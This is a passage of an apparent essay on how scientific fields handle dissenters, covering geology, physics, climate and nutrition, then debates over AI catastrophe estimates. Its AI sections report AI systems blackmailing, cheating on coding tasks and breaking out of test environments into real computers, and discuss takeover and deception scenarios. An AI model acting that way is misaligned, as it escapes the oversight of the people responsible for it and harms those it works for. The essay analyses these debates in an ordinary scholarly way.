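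Scientists often learn what their colleagues think without learning why. Zollman's review describes a simple model of this from economics. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag, look at them in private, and say aloud whether they think the bag contains more red or more blue. Suppose the first person says red, and the second draws two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red, so the two draws together contain at least as many red as blue, and perhaps more. The second person therefore says red too. The third may draw mostly blue and still say red, for the same reason. A long line of people can all say red even though most of them drew mostly blue and none of them reasoned badly.

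In experiments with volunteers, groups wasted information much as the model predicts, but some people ignored the crowd and relied on their own marbles, which helped those who came later. Such a dissenter is useful even if probably wrong, because saying "blue" is the only way to tell the others about the blue marbles. If Curry's guess about a "nerdy middle" of climate scientists with private doubts is correct, their colleagues are missing this kind of information, though unlike the volunteers they can read each other's data.

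Most of these models keep the same people in the group throughout, so they can't show evaporative cooling. The models that come closest let people choose whom to listen to. If people prefer those who already agree with them, the group tends to split into camps.

### What a field owes its critics

Even a field with plenty of dissenters can ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces interest in criticism back to John Stuart Mill, who thought people need it even when they are right, because otherwise they forget the reasons for their beliefs. Karl Popper saw it mainly as a way to get rid of false theories. Helen Longino, who wrote the entry, is best known for asking what a community must do before criticism can have these effects, and she settled on four conditions.

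The community needs recognized *venues* for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and must treat criticism there as real scientific work. It also needs *uptake*, meaning that people change their views in response to criticism. There must be *shared standards* that critics can appeal to, so that their objections are more than complaints. Finally, Longino asks for *tempered equality* of intellectual authority. A view shouldn't win because a powerful person holds it, but the equality is tempered because people differ in knowledge and skill.

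American geology between the wars had venues and standards, but a few editors and textbook authors had far too much authority to satisfy the last condition. Dissenters must meet the uptake condition too, and someone who repeats an objection for decades without addressing the replies doesn't meet it. Mainstream scientists often don't meet it either. The same encyclopedia entry cites work by John Ioannidis and others showing that researchers seldom try to replicate results, and that claims can persist in the literature after other studies have contradicted them.

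### When dissent does harm

If a field has to answer its critics, well-funded critics can keep it busy indefinitely. In 2015 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued, with climate science as their main example, that some dissent damages knowledge as well as policy. Scientists lose time answering bad objections, and some start to avoid certain topics or to state their conclusions more weakly than the evidence justifies.

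Biddle and Leuschner held that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful when four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences; the dissenting research violates established standards; its methods guard much more against needless regulation of producers than against danger to the public; and wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would mostly harm different people than wrongly accepting it. A tobacco company's study designed to miss a link between smoking and cancer meets all four. If the study is wrong, smokers die, and if regulators wrongly ignore it, the company loses sales.

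Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that such criteria can't reliably separate bad dissent from good. Scientists often disagree about the standards themselves, so a dissenter who breaks one may be making a mistake or deliberately challenging it. People with different values also disagree about which consequences are severe. A field that used the criteria to dismiss critics might silence some who were right and lose some of the public's trust. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would put more effort into earning that trust and openly discussing the values behind a policy.

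Wegener's case supports their point about standards, since American geologists thought he had broken the rules of sound method, and he was right that the continents had moved. But Biddle and Leuschner count dissent as harmful only if it meets all four of their conditions, and Wegener's did not, because his theory threatened no one's health or profits. Their test seems reasonable for research that a company commissions to protect a product. It is less useful for judging Curry or Taubes, and it doesn't cover dissenters who exaggerate a danger, although they can waste scientists' time too.

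### What happens to a field when its star dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this on American biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* From a list of 12,935 elite scientists, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used a program that groups articles by subject to find the 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had been working.

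They compared these subfields with 31,142 others whose stars had lived, to see what would have happened without the deaths. Each match started from a pair of similar papers. For instance, they matched a 1998 paper on yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, with ten others from the same journal and year, including one on hepatitis C by a scientist of about the same age.

After a star died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which made up the loss within five years. The newcomers mostly came from other fields rather than from the star's existing competitors. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature and were less likely to cite the star. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited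 quarter didn't rise.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to keep people out. Fewer than 1% of them sat on NIH grant review panels. Outsiders apparently didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. Jeffreys may have deterred research on continental drift in the same way, without having to reject anyone's paper. After a star's death, fewer newcomers entered the field if the star's collaborators were close-knit or held positions that let them control funding and publication.

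Hirschman's scheme has no category for people who stay out of a field because of who is in it. They neither leave nor complain, so a study like this one may be the only way to detect them. The study doesn't show that they were dissenters, or that they were right and the star was wrong, since citations measure influence rather than truth. Azoulay and his co-authors also warn against applying the result to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where huge teams share one machine.

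### What intimidation does to scientists

*Stress and Quits Among Intimidated Scientists* (2024), by Peetz, Murray and colleagues at Griffith University in Australia, reports the largest survey on the subject. In late 2020, the researchers emailed invitations to scientists who had published on climate, on food and plants, or on astronomy. They included astronomy because it is rarely controversial. The survey got usable answers from 2,086 people around the world, 41% of whom had experienced some form of intimidation in the previous five years, whether from a lobby group, a boss or a colleague.

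That percentage is probably too high for scientists in general. Only 2.9% of those who received the invitation gave usable answers, and people with a bad experience to report had more reason to spend half an hour or more on the questions. The survey may also have missed many who had left science, since about a fifth of the invitations bounced or were blocked. Only 118 respondents described themselves as climate scientists.

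*The Advancement of Knowledge amidst Exit, Voice and Silence Responses* (Peetz, Hales and colleagues, 2025) reports that many scientists who had been intimidated left their job, their research field or science altogether. After their most serious incident, 23% spoke about their research less often, and 20% spoke about it more. Their response seemed to depend on how much the incident had damaged their confidence, and on whether senior managers supported them and encouraged independent research.

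Peetz and colleagues also found that support, especially from senior management, was much more closely related to whether people quit than stress was. The most supportive people were often outside the organization, but their help had a very different effect on quitting from help inside it. The researchers had suspected beforehand that a scientist with good friends outside the organization and none inside might decide to leave.

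The survey covers scientists under attack, many of whom hold the majority view. It also can't prove that good management keeps people talking, because confident scientists may be better at getting their managers' support. Still, two government scientists in nutrition fit the pattern closely. Flegal had her agency's backing and stayed, while Hall couldn't get a promise of independence from his and left.

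## Which institutional features kept dissent productive?

The models in the last section give reasons to keep a minority view going for a while. Universities and funders also need to know how to get something useful out of that minority, and the four histories are a rough guide.

| Field | Dissenters | Course taken | Who paid them | Shared test? | What the field gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
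| Geology | Holmes, Carey and Irving, for moving continents | Voice, from outside the United States | Mainly universities in Britain and Australia | Yes, from the 1950s | Magnetic evidence, and a textbook that trained later researchers |
| Geology | Carey, for an expanding Earth | Voice | University of Tasmania | Yes | A useful symposium, then little |
| Physics | Smolin | Rival program | Perimeter Institute, founded with private money | No | A modest alternative theory, still untested |
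| Physics | Woit | Exit to mathematics, with voice | Columbia's mathematics department | No | Public argument about hiring, and a few corrected facts |
| Climate | Christy and Spencer | Voice | University of Alabama in Huntsville | Yes | A satellite record that others could correct |
| Climate | Muller | Rival program | Private donors, including a Koch foundation | Yes | A larger set of thermometer records |
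| Climate | Curry | Exit, with voice | Georgia Tech, then her own company | Partly | Criticism of how the field reports uncertainty |
| Climate | Climate Working Group | Voice, with state backing | Energy Department | None agreed | A long rebuttal, mostly of known material |
| Climate | Hansen | Voice, continued after leaving NASA | NASA, then Columbia University | Partly | A forecast that others are now checking |
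| Nutrition | Taubes and Attia | Rival program | Mainly the Arnold Foundation | Trials, but no agreed verdict | Three trials |
| Nutrition | Flegal | Voice | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Partly | A better estimate of deaths from obesity |

No single course of action worked best for dissenters. Muller and Smolin both worked in rival programs, but only Muller's produced a measurement tool the whole field could use. Being right also mattered less than one might expect, since Christy, Spencer and Muller were each wrong on an important point and still left climate science with better data. The institutions around the dissenters probably explain more. Six institutional features look promising, though each has at least one case that doesn't fit.

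### A shared test

The clearest difference between the disputes that progressed and those that stalled is whether both sides shared a test. Geologists argued about fossils and sunken land bridges for decades, until magnetism in old rocks gave them something new to measure. String theory's critics had salaries, an institute and a large audience, but twenty years after their two books there is still no measurement that both sides accept as decisive.

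Letting opponents repeat the test themselves helps a lot. According to RealClimate, Christy and Spencer introduced the time-of-day error into the satellite record in 1998, while revising their numbers in response to the previous correction. Christy used the faulty numbers in testimony to the Senate. Mears and Wentz were able to find the mistake because they could start again from the same raw readings.

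NuSI is an awkward case because its founders approved the design of a test, paid for it and rejected the result. Kahneman described the general problem in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture on getting opponents to work together: "People don't change their minds." Jeffreys didn't change his, but most geologists accepted plate tectonics while he was still objecting, so a test can settle a question for a field without converting the people who started the argument.

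A shared test therefore looks nearly necessary for settling a large question, though smaller questions can sometimes be settled without one. For example, Polchinski answered Smolin's argument about the paths of light just by working out what it implied.

### Several employers and funders

Cambridge failed Irving's thesis and an American journal rejected his Australian results, but he found a job in Canberra and a British journal published the paper. If one committee had controlled all the posts and journals, geologists might have waited much longer for their first comparison between continents.

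String theory's critics complained about a system with dozens of employers. North American physics departments make their own hiring decisions, but they ask many of the same senior people for letters and recruit heavily from a few graduate schools. A young theorist whom one department turned down could expect much the same judgment from the next. Smolin wanted to limit any one research program to a third of a field's funding. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, a blog post about *The Trouble With Physics*, the blogger calls this naive, because string theorists could simply declare that their work was several programs. The limit might not have changed much anyway, since by Poppitz's counts string theorists' share of new jobs had already fallen to about a third before Smolin's book came out. (New jobs are only a rough guide to funding, since older professors keep theirs.)

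A better explanation from the same blogger is that funders avoid risky work because nobody rewards them for picking the next Einstein. The blogger suggests giving part of a Nobel Prize's money and prestige to the people who decided to fund the research. A commenter adds a second-hand story about a run of original papers that all thanked the same official at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Apparently some officials there had enough authority to back a line of work for years without a committee's approval. This anecdote fits Kitcher's point that a person with some power can shift effort in ways isolated scientists can't.

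Rich donors have filled some of the gap, rather haphazardly. According to Scientific American's *Journalist Gary Taubes Raises Bucks to Disprove His Diet Theory*, Arnold contacted Taubes after hearing him on the radio. Few dissenters are well known enough to attract a donor this way. Whether funders judge by different standards matters more than how many there are, and string theory had many employers who didn't differ in this way.

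### Posts that don't depend on the verdict

Woit could attack string theory because mathematicians decided whether he kept his job. Carey could teach in Tasmania that continents move because American geologists had no say over his department. Flegal also had job security, and her agency accepted her estimate over its director's.

Curry resigned even though she had tenure and more standing than most professors. She had chaired her school at Georgia Tech from 2002 to 2014, according to the résumé she submitted to Congress (Curry, 2019). While considering whether to resign, she reminded herself that in principle she could do whatever she wanted. She still left, and wrote that the private sector seemed a more "honest" place for a scientist in a politicized field, at least for one who is her own boss.

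Her tenure couldn't protect her students, who would need jobs from people who disagreed with her. That suggests protecting people earlier in their careers, as Smolin's proposed ten-year fellowships would have done. Tenure also can't make colleagues take an argument seriously.

A secure post lets a scientist keep dissenting, but it doesn't make the dissent any better. Carey's security served him just as well when he was campaigning for an expanding Earth. A field that protects its dissenters will end up supporting some who are wrong, as Carey was about this, but they do fairly little harm because their colleagues are free to ignore them.

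### Terms fixed in advance by opponents

The evidence for adversarial collaboration is thinner, because none of the four fields ran a full one. The argument for it comes mostly from behavioral science. *Keep your enemies close*, an article on that field, points out that researchers have great freedom in how they measure an idea and can choose a measure that protects their favorite theory. Opponents who must agree on the measure beforehand lose that freedom.

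The study of 17 men shows how much can depend on choosing the main measurement in advance. The increase in calories burned was well below the team's threshold when measured in sealed chambers and just above it when measured with labeled water, so anyone who waited for the results could have picked the method that suited their side. Hall's plan had already given priority to the chambers, which is a good reason to prefer his reading.

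WIRED reports that the researchers also had a follow-up in mind for either outcome. If the low-carbohydrate diet made people burn calories faster, they would repeat the study with a bigger group, and if it made little difference, they could test hunger instead. But nobody had got NuSI's founders to say what result would count against their view. Taubes seems to have seen part of the problem, and by 2018 he was proposing an oversight committee to make sure everyone agreed on methods and statistics from the outset.

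In *A more complete picture of the collapse of NuSI*, Guyenet doubts that joint control would have worked with these particular people. He admired the idea in general but thought that some on NuSI's side had beliefs and incentives too strong for it to be safe. This is a difficulty because the people who need an adversarial collaboration usually have strong beliefs.

Terms can also be wrong, as they were in the first plan Ludwig's group registered. An opponent who had helped write the plan might have caught the mistake, or could at least have approved the correction.

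*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (Isch, 2025) offers guidance for scholars and journals that want to try the method, and opens with Karl Popper's remark that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". The reasoning is persuasive, but the four histories neither confirm nor refute it. They do suggest that, besides agreeing on a design, each side should write down which result would count against its position.

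### A duty to answer objections

The IPCC has the most developed procedure for objections in any of the four fields. Under its rules (IPCC, 2013), authors should identify opposing views that have significant scientific support. If important differences remain after the review, an annex to the report should describe them.

Opening the review to almost anyone has caught mistakes. *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter by a lead author of the 2021 report, says that reviewers with no scientific affiliation occasionally found significant errors. A false accusation also improved the process. In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz and others charged the IPCC with corrupting peer review by changing a chapter after its final meeting. Governments had agreed to the change, but the dispute exposed unclear rules about how a review should end. In 1999 the panel revised those rules and created the role of review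 editor.

McKitrick reviewed the 2007 report and thought the procedure was ineffective. In *Submission to the Inter-Academy Council Independent Review*, McKitrick (2010) complained that his disagreements with the authors were never resolved and that no annex appeared. Phil Jones was responsible for an important thermometer record and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed criticism of it. McKitrick added that the authors had inserted a warning about the statistics of warming trends at reviewers' request, then deleted it after the review closed. This is one party's account of his own disputes, but the conflict of interest was real. The rules also make the authors responsible for the final text, so a review editor can object but can't overrule them.

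McKitrick had argued that the growth of cities and other changes in land use had contaminated the thermometer record. The review did not settle that complaint, and the part about cities stayed open until Muller answered it with his measurements.

The duty to answer is also a heavy burden. Lead authors, all volunteers, had more than 300 comments each to answer for the 2021 report. *Peer Review*, written by a lead author, reports that one chapter had three review editors and that only one of them was exceptionally diligent.

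Comments that challenge how a report frames an issue are the least successful. When the IPCC was preparing its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, many reviewers were uneasy that the draft presented burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide as workable on a huge scale. Authors deflected some of this criticism by replying that the IPCC may not prescribe policy, and the framing stayed. In *Peer Review*, the author admits to having sometimes used the same excuse. These reviewers weren't questioning whether the world is warming, so the problem isn't only prejudice against skeptics.

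McKitrick argues that the Climate Working Group's process was more open than the IPCC's. He is right that the IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until the report is finished, but the Climate Working Group had no independent editor to judge its replies. He also says that court-imposed conditions now bar it from replying as a group. Three of its members did debate Dessler in Austin in February 2026. *Koonin's Continuing Calumnies* (Gavin 2026), a hostile account, describes the event as a rehash of the group's findings. A debate gives both sides an audience but doesn't require anyone to judge whether their answers are good enough.

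Dessler thinks that sending reviews straight to authors and asking them to use the good ones would be "disastrously ineffective". McKitrick's complaint about the IPCC is similar, although the two men agree on little else. Requiring authors to answer reviewers seems to work well for errors of detail. Bigger objections also need a referee with some power over the authors, and probably a test.

### Distance from policy fights

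Dissent was sometimes productive even in the middle of a policy fight. Muller worked in one, with money from a family that opposed climate policy, and produced one of the most useful studies in the table. The satellite record's importance to that fight also gave other scientists a reason to recalculate it. Distance from law and industry didn't guarantee a resolution. No industry stood to lose money if continents moved, and the argument about them stayed fairly civil compared with climate science, but string theory is at least as far from any law or industry and its disputes remain unsettled.

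Political attention did harm when a sponsor needed a particular answer and controlled the process. McKitrick says the Climate Working Group demanded and received complete editorial independence. By his account, its members never met the EPA officials working on the endangerment finding, and they asked the government to publish their report separately from the EPA's proposal. The government published both on the same day.

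Even if all of that is correct, the five had only limited independence. They could write what they believed, but Wright knew roughly what that was when he picked them, and his department controlled the review and the release. Muller's donors may well have hoped for a different result, but they couldn't choose his reviewers or hold back his findings. The US Navy had no preference about whether the continents had moved when it paid for surveys of the sea floor.

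So distance from politics seems less important than having a sponsor that doesn't care about the answer or can't control it.

### Features that need each other

Most of these features did little on their own. The Perimeter Institute gave critics of string theory money and security but no test to run. NuSI had money and tests but no agreement on what the results would mean. The IPCC makes its authors answer every comment but gives no one the power to reject a bad answer.

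Irving, Muller, Flegal, and Christy and Spencer all had jobs or funding that didn't depend on what they found, and data that their opponents could check. That combination comes closest to a recipe for productive dissent. Ludwig had both when he ran his trial with NuSI's money, and his result is still the best evidence on the dissenters' side. Smolin and Woit, by contrast, had no decisive data, and the Climate Working Group was reviewing other people's data for a department that wanted a new policy.

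Dissenters also need support before a decisive test is available. Carey and Holmes drew salaries for years before anyone could use rock magnetism to compare continents. If funders had waited for that test before supporting them, fewer people would have been ready to run it or believe the result. But nobody can predict how long a decisive test will take to arrive, and twenty years after Smolin's book, physicists still don't know whether one is coming.

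### Did leaving ever help the field left behind?

These histories contain no clear case of exit keeping dissent productive. Geologists hardly noticed when Morley left. String theorists learned nothing from Sigurdsson's move to astrophysics until he wrote about it. Curry's resignation got plenty of attention, but it left young skeptics with one fewer professor to turn to.

Leaving an employer to work on the same question elsewhere has a better record. Irving's move to Canberra gave geologists a polar wander path from a second continent, although he hadn't left in protest. Smolin's move to Ontario helped establish a place to work on alternatives to string theory.

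Hall left two sponsors, and it's hard to say that either departure changed much. His resignation from the NuSI project effectively shut down his research group there, but the Arnold Foundation kept funding work on the same question. His early retirement from the NIH at least embarrassed the people he was complaining about, but the NIH lost his ward studies. Uncertainty Principles' *NIH Nutrition Research Takes it on the Chin* quotes the nutritionist Marion Nestle, who called the retirement a "national tragedy" and thought it cast doubt on the credibility of Kennedy's health movement.

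The study of star biomedical scientists who died suggests that a field sometimes gains from losing a dominant figure whom outsiders didn't want to challenge. Dissenters are seldom in that position, and when they leave, the majority has one fewer critic to answer.

### How far four cases can go

Six features that a field either has or lacks can combine in 64 ways, and the comparison covers only four fields and 11 rows of dissenters. Many different rules would fit so few cases. Choosing other fields, or other people from these four, might change how the features rank.

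People also draw opposite lessons from the same history. Physics Today reports that in 2013 Oreskes compared those who reject the evidence of human-caused warming with Jeffreys, who kept his view as contrary evidence mounted. A skeptic could just as easily compare them with Wegener.

Productive dissent doesn't have to be correct, but hindsight is still a problem when judging it. In 1950 the last column would have been nearly empty for supporters of continental drift, who had a textbook and some unpopular papers to show for almost forty years of argument. Loop quantum gravity and Hansen's estimate may also look very different in another thirty years.

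Nearly everyone in the table wrote a book, ran an institute or argued in public. The table omits scientists who lost faith in their field and quietly took another job, and those who stayed and said nothing. Some of the features may therefore be what a dissenter needs to become famous. If secure posts mainly prevent quiet departures, this comparison would hardly show their benefit.

Finally, the cause may run the other way, because testable disputes attract money, careful procedures and able people. This makes those things look more effective than they are. Arnold could pay for diet trials because scientists already knew how to run them, whereas no donor could have bought a decisive test of string theory for $40 million. Geology is a partial exception, because Blackett and the navies wanted their magnetometers for other purposes before anyone used them to test continental drift.

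## What have people who dispute AI catastrophe estimates done so far?

Most dissenters in the older fields knew which majority view they were rejecting, but it is hard to say what the majority view on AI catastrophe is. Safety researchers, other AI researchers and forecasters give very different numbers, often in answer to different questions. Even people who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, and Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, both think AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether the company is behaving responsibly.

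### What the surveys asked

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts began the best-known survey of AI researchers by writing to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. Of these, 2,778 took part, and each received one of three similar questions about extinction, chosen at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey and also cites a 2022 study that included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

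The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest figures, which cover a panel of AI scientists, executives, policy researchers and economists. The last row of the table covers leaders in AI safety and related fields who were about to attend a private summit.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI makes humanity extinct by 2100 | 0.38% |
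| AI experts in the same study | 2022 | AI makes humanity extinct by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers | October 2023 | The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | October 2023 | The same outcome because humans can't control AI | 10% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
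| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | The same event, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

These events differ a lot. A catastrophe as the panel defined it could leave almost 90% of people alive. The question the safety leaders answered didn't mention AI, and several of them thought humanity could permanently lose control without dying out. One of them put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

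Wording also affects answers illogically. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet researchers asked about losing control gave a median of 10%, while those asked the general question gave 5%. A gap of a few percentage points between two surveys may therefore mean little.

The panel's estimates of risk depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. Two people could accept the panel's medians for both slow and rapid progress and still disagree about the overall risk. Assuming nothing in between, someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall risk at 6%, while someone who was 90% sure of rapid progress would put it at 9.2%.

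Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as one. The median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 70% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert. Superforecasters seem to doubt mainly that such events would lead to extinction.

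The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered nearly the same question as the 1,321 researchers and, before the event began, gave an average estimate of 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. The safety leaders are a selected group too, and one critic thought the summit's organizers had invited people who represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

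Critics have similarly charged that worried people inflated the result of AI Impacts' survey of researchers, since only 15% of those contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also relays the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts people from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. On the first charge, AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. More persuasively, respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. That answers the charge well, but it doesn't make the 5% accurate. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, calls the forecasts rough estimates. They are also three years old, and AI has changed greatly since.

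### Is there a consensus to dissent from?

Individual estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, at under 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. It lists Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, at 10–20%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a different figure for Hinton on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a page titled *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they report that his independent personal assessment is above 50%. Both figures could be honest if Hinton lowers his public estimate to allow for less worried colleagues. But anyone who averages Hinton's public figure with those colleagues' figures counts their views twice. The people drawing marbles in the economists'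 model lost information in much the same way.

Most AI researchers seem to agree that catastrophe is unlikely but worth working to prevent. In the 2023 survey, 58% saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. But 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% attributed people's concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

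*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found the same combination in a much smaller survey of 111 people. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

Whether someone counts as a dissenter therefore depends on the group they are compared with. A researcher who gives a 5% estimate is typical of the 2023 survey, but would be far above the median superforecaster and would tie for the lowest estimate among the 59 safety leaders. LeCun rejects the view, held by most AI researchers, that the risk is worth taking seriously. Yudkowsky, at over 95%, is far above the median of every group in the table.

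Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lack of consensus is itself a bad sign. They compare AI researchers to physicists who still disagree about the basic principles of their field while making bigger and bigger explosions. Their argument is a fair reason not to take comfort from the disagreement, but it doesn't show which side is right. String theorists and their critics have also disagreed for decades without endangering anyone.

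### Who stays to argue?

In 2023 Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, explained why he distrusted estimates as high as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was about 10%. He thought a small, clever community had spent years developing arguments for AI doom, while nobody had put comparable effort into arguments against it. Someone who hears the case and thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of being true will usually do something else rather than spend years working out exactly what is wrong with it.

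Sempere compared arguments about AI risk to Christian apologetics. A believer who has studied the standard objections can beat most casual doubters in an argument, but that is little evidence that God exists. Similarly, newcomers to AI risk each raise their own objection to people who have already prepared an answer. The community can win every one of these arguments even if all the objections together would outweigh its case. The effect resembles evaporative cooling, in which skeptics leave a group and its remaining members are more convinced on average, except that many of the missing skeptics never joined.

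The best reply is that this would be true of any new theory, including correct ones. Continental drift also had a few devoted supporters and many geologists who didn't bother to refute it carefully. Sempere accepted that the argument can't show who is right, but used it as a reason to trust his own impression of the debate less.

Field's survey can support either side. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field concluded that safety researchers need to explain their concepts better. But if Sempere is right, people who find the whole subject implausible don't bother to learn its vocabulary.

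In the 2023 survey, respondents who had barely thought about the subject still gave a median of 5%, so a selection of arguments inside the safety community can't easily explain that figure. Such selection could explain some of the difference between 5% and the safety leaders' 25%, and more of the difference between 5% and 80%.

Some people complain that the safety community excludes pessimists instead. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced* (funnyfranco, 2025) is by an outsider who thinks extinction is close to inevitable. funnyfranco argues that researchers can say that making AI safe is hard, but if they say it is impossible, their colleagues will stop listening and they will have no hope of a grant. Readers voted the essay down to −5.

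A low score is poor evidence of suppression, since readers may have found the essay weak. Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic and remains one of the best-known people in the field. But the point about money has some merit, because funders pay researchers to look for solutions, and someone who thinks there are none has little to propose.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, partly supports both complaints. Several experts thought the field was too insular or had too little independent thought, while others said it had put people off by pushing extreme views. Many criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The interviewer approached some MIRI staff, but none was available, so the most pessimistic part of the field is missing.

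### Can anyone test the case for doom?

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers don't write an AI system's goals directly, but train it by making vast numbers of small adjustments that improve its performance. Evolution shaped humans in a loosely similar way, and nobody watching it could have predicted that they would love ice cream. They conclude that a trained AI will also end up wanting things its makers never intended, and that once it is more powerful than people, it will kill them as a side effect of getting those things. They argue that engineers can't learn from this failure as they learn from plane crashes, because nobody will survive to try again.

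Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) try to refute the case for AI catastrophe in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Critics tell them that their company will help destroy the world, so they have a personal and financial interest in the outcome of the dispute.

They reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts the whole network that produces behavior, much as learning changes a child's brain, so its results should be easier to predict. They also doubt that engineers will get only one attempt at making AI safe. They expect AI systems to pass through a stage when, like Microsoft, the systems are too strong for anyone to switch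 off easily but too weak to take over the world, and people can find and fix problems during that stage.

The critics' main complaint is about evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems misbehaving, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of these things, so the cases don't show that AI has alien desires. When AI systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever it wanted. Barnett and colleagues call this theory unfalsifiable, because its supporters can fit any behavior to it afterward.

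In a strong reply to the essay's point about alien desires, one reader commented that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too, so it may not matter whether an AI's motives are alien or human. Another reader argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. That would make the theory hard to test in time, but it could still be true.

Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for predictions about today's systems. But like the founders of the Nutrition Science Initiative, they don't name an observation that would change their own minds.

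Events since then haven't settled the dispute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computers (Huamani 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). A pessimist can point out that the companies lost control of their own models. Barnett and colleagues could answer that nobody died, and that the companies noticed, paused some tests and added safeguards, which is how engineers usually make a technology safer.

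### Would there be time to react?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt high estimates for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganize the work around it. They expect hospitals, banks and governments to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would leave time to keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI, so they disagree with many safety researchers about policy as well as risk.

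The most serious reply is that an AI company can put its own systems to work immediately. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, warns that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, each improvement provides more and better researchers to make the next one. Capabilities could then rise very quickly inside a company, whatever hospitals and banks are doing. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

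Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this and still doubt that a very capable system could quickly gain power outside the company that built it. So part of the disagreement is about how much of the world's computing, money and machinery such a system could control before people stopped it. The comparison with electricity offers little guidance on that, because electricity can't do research or break into computers.

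### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that the researcher thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure they faced, though he didn't call it fake. He believed that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this choice alone.

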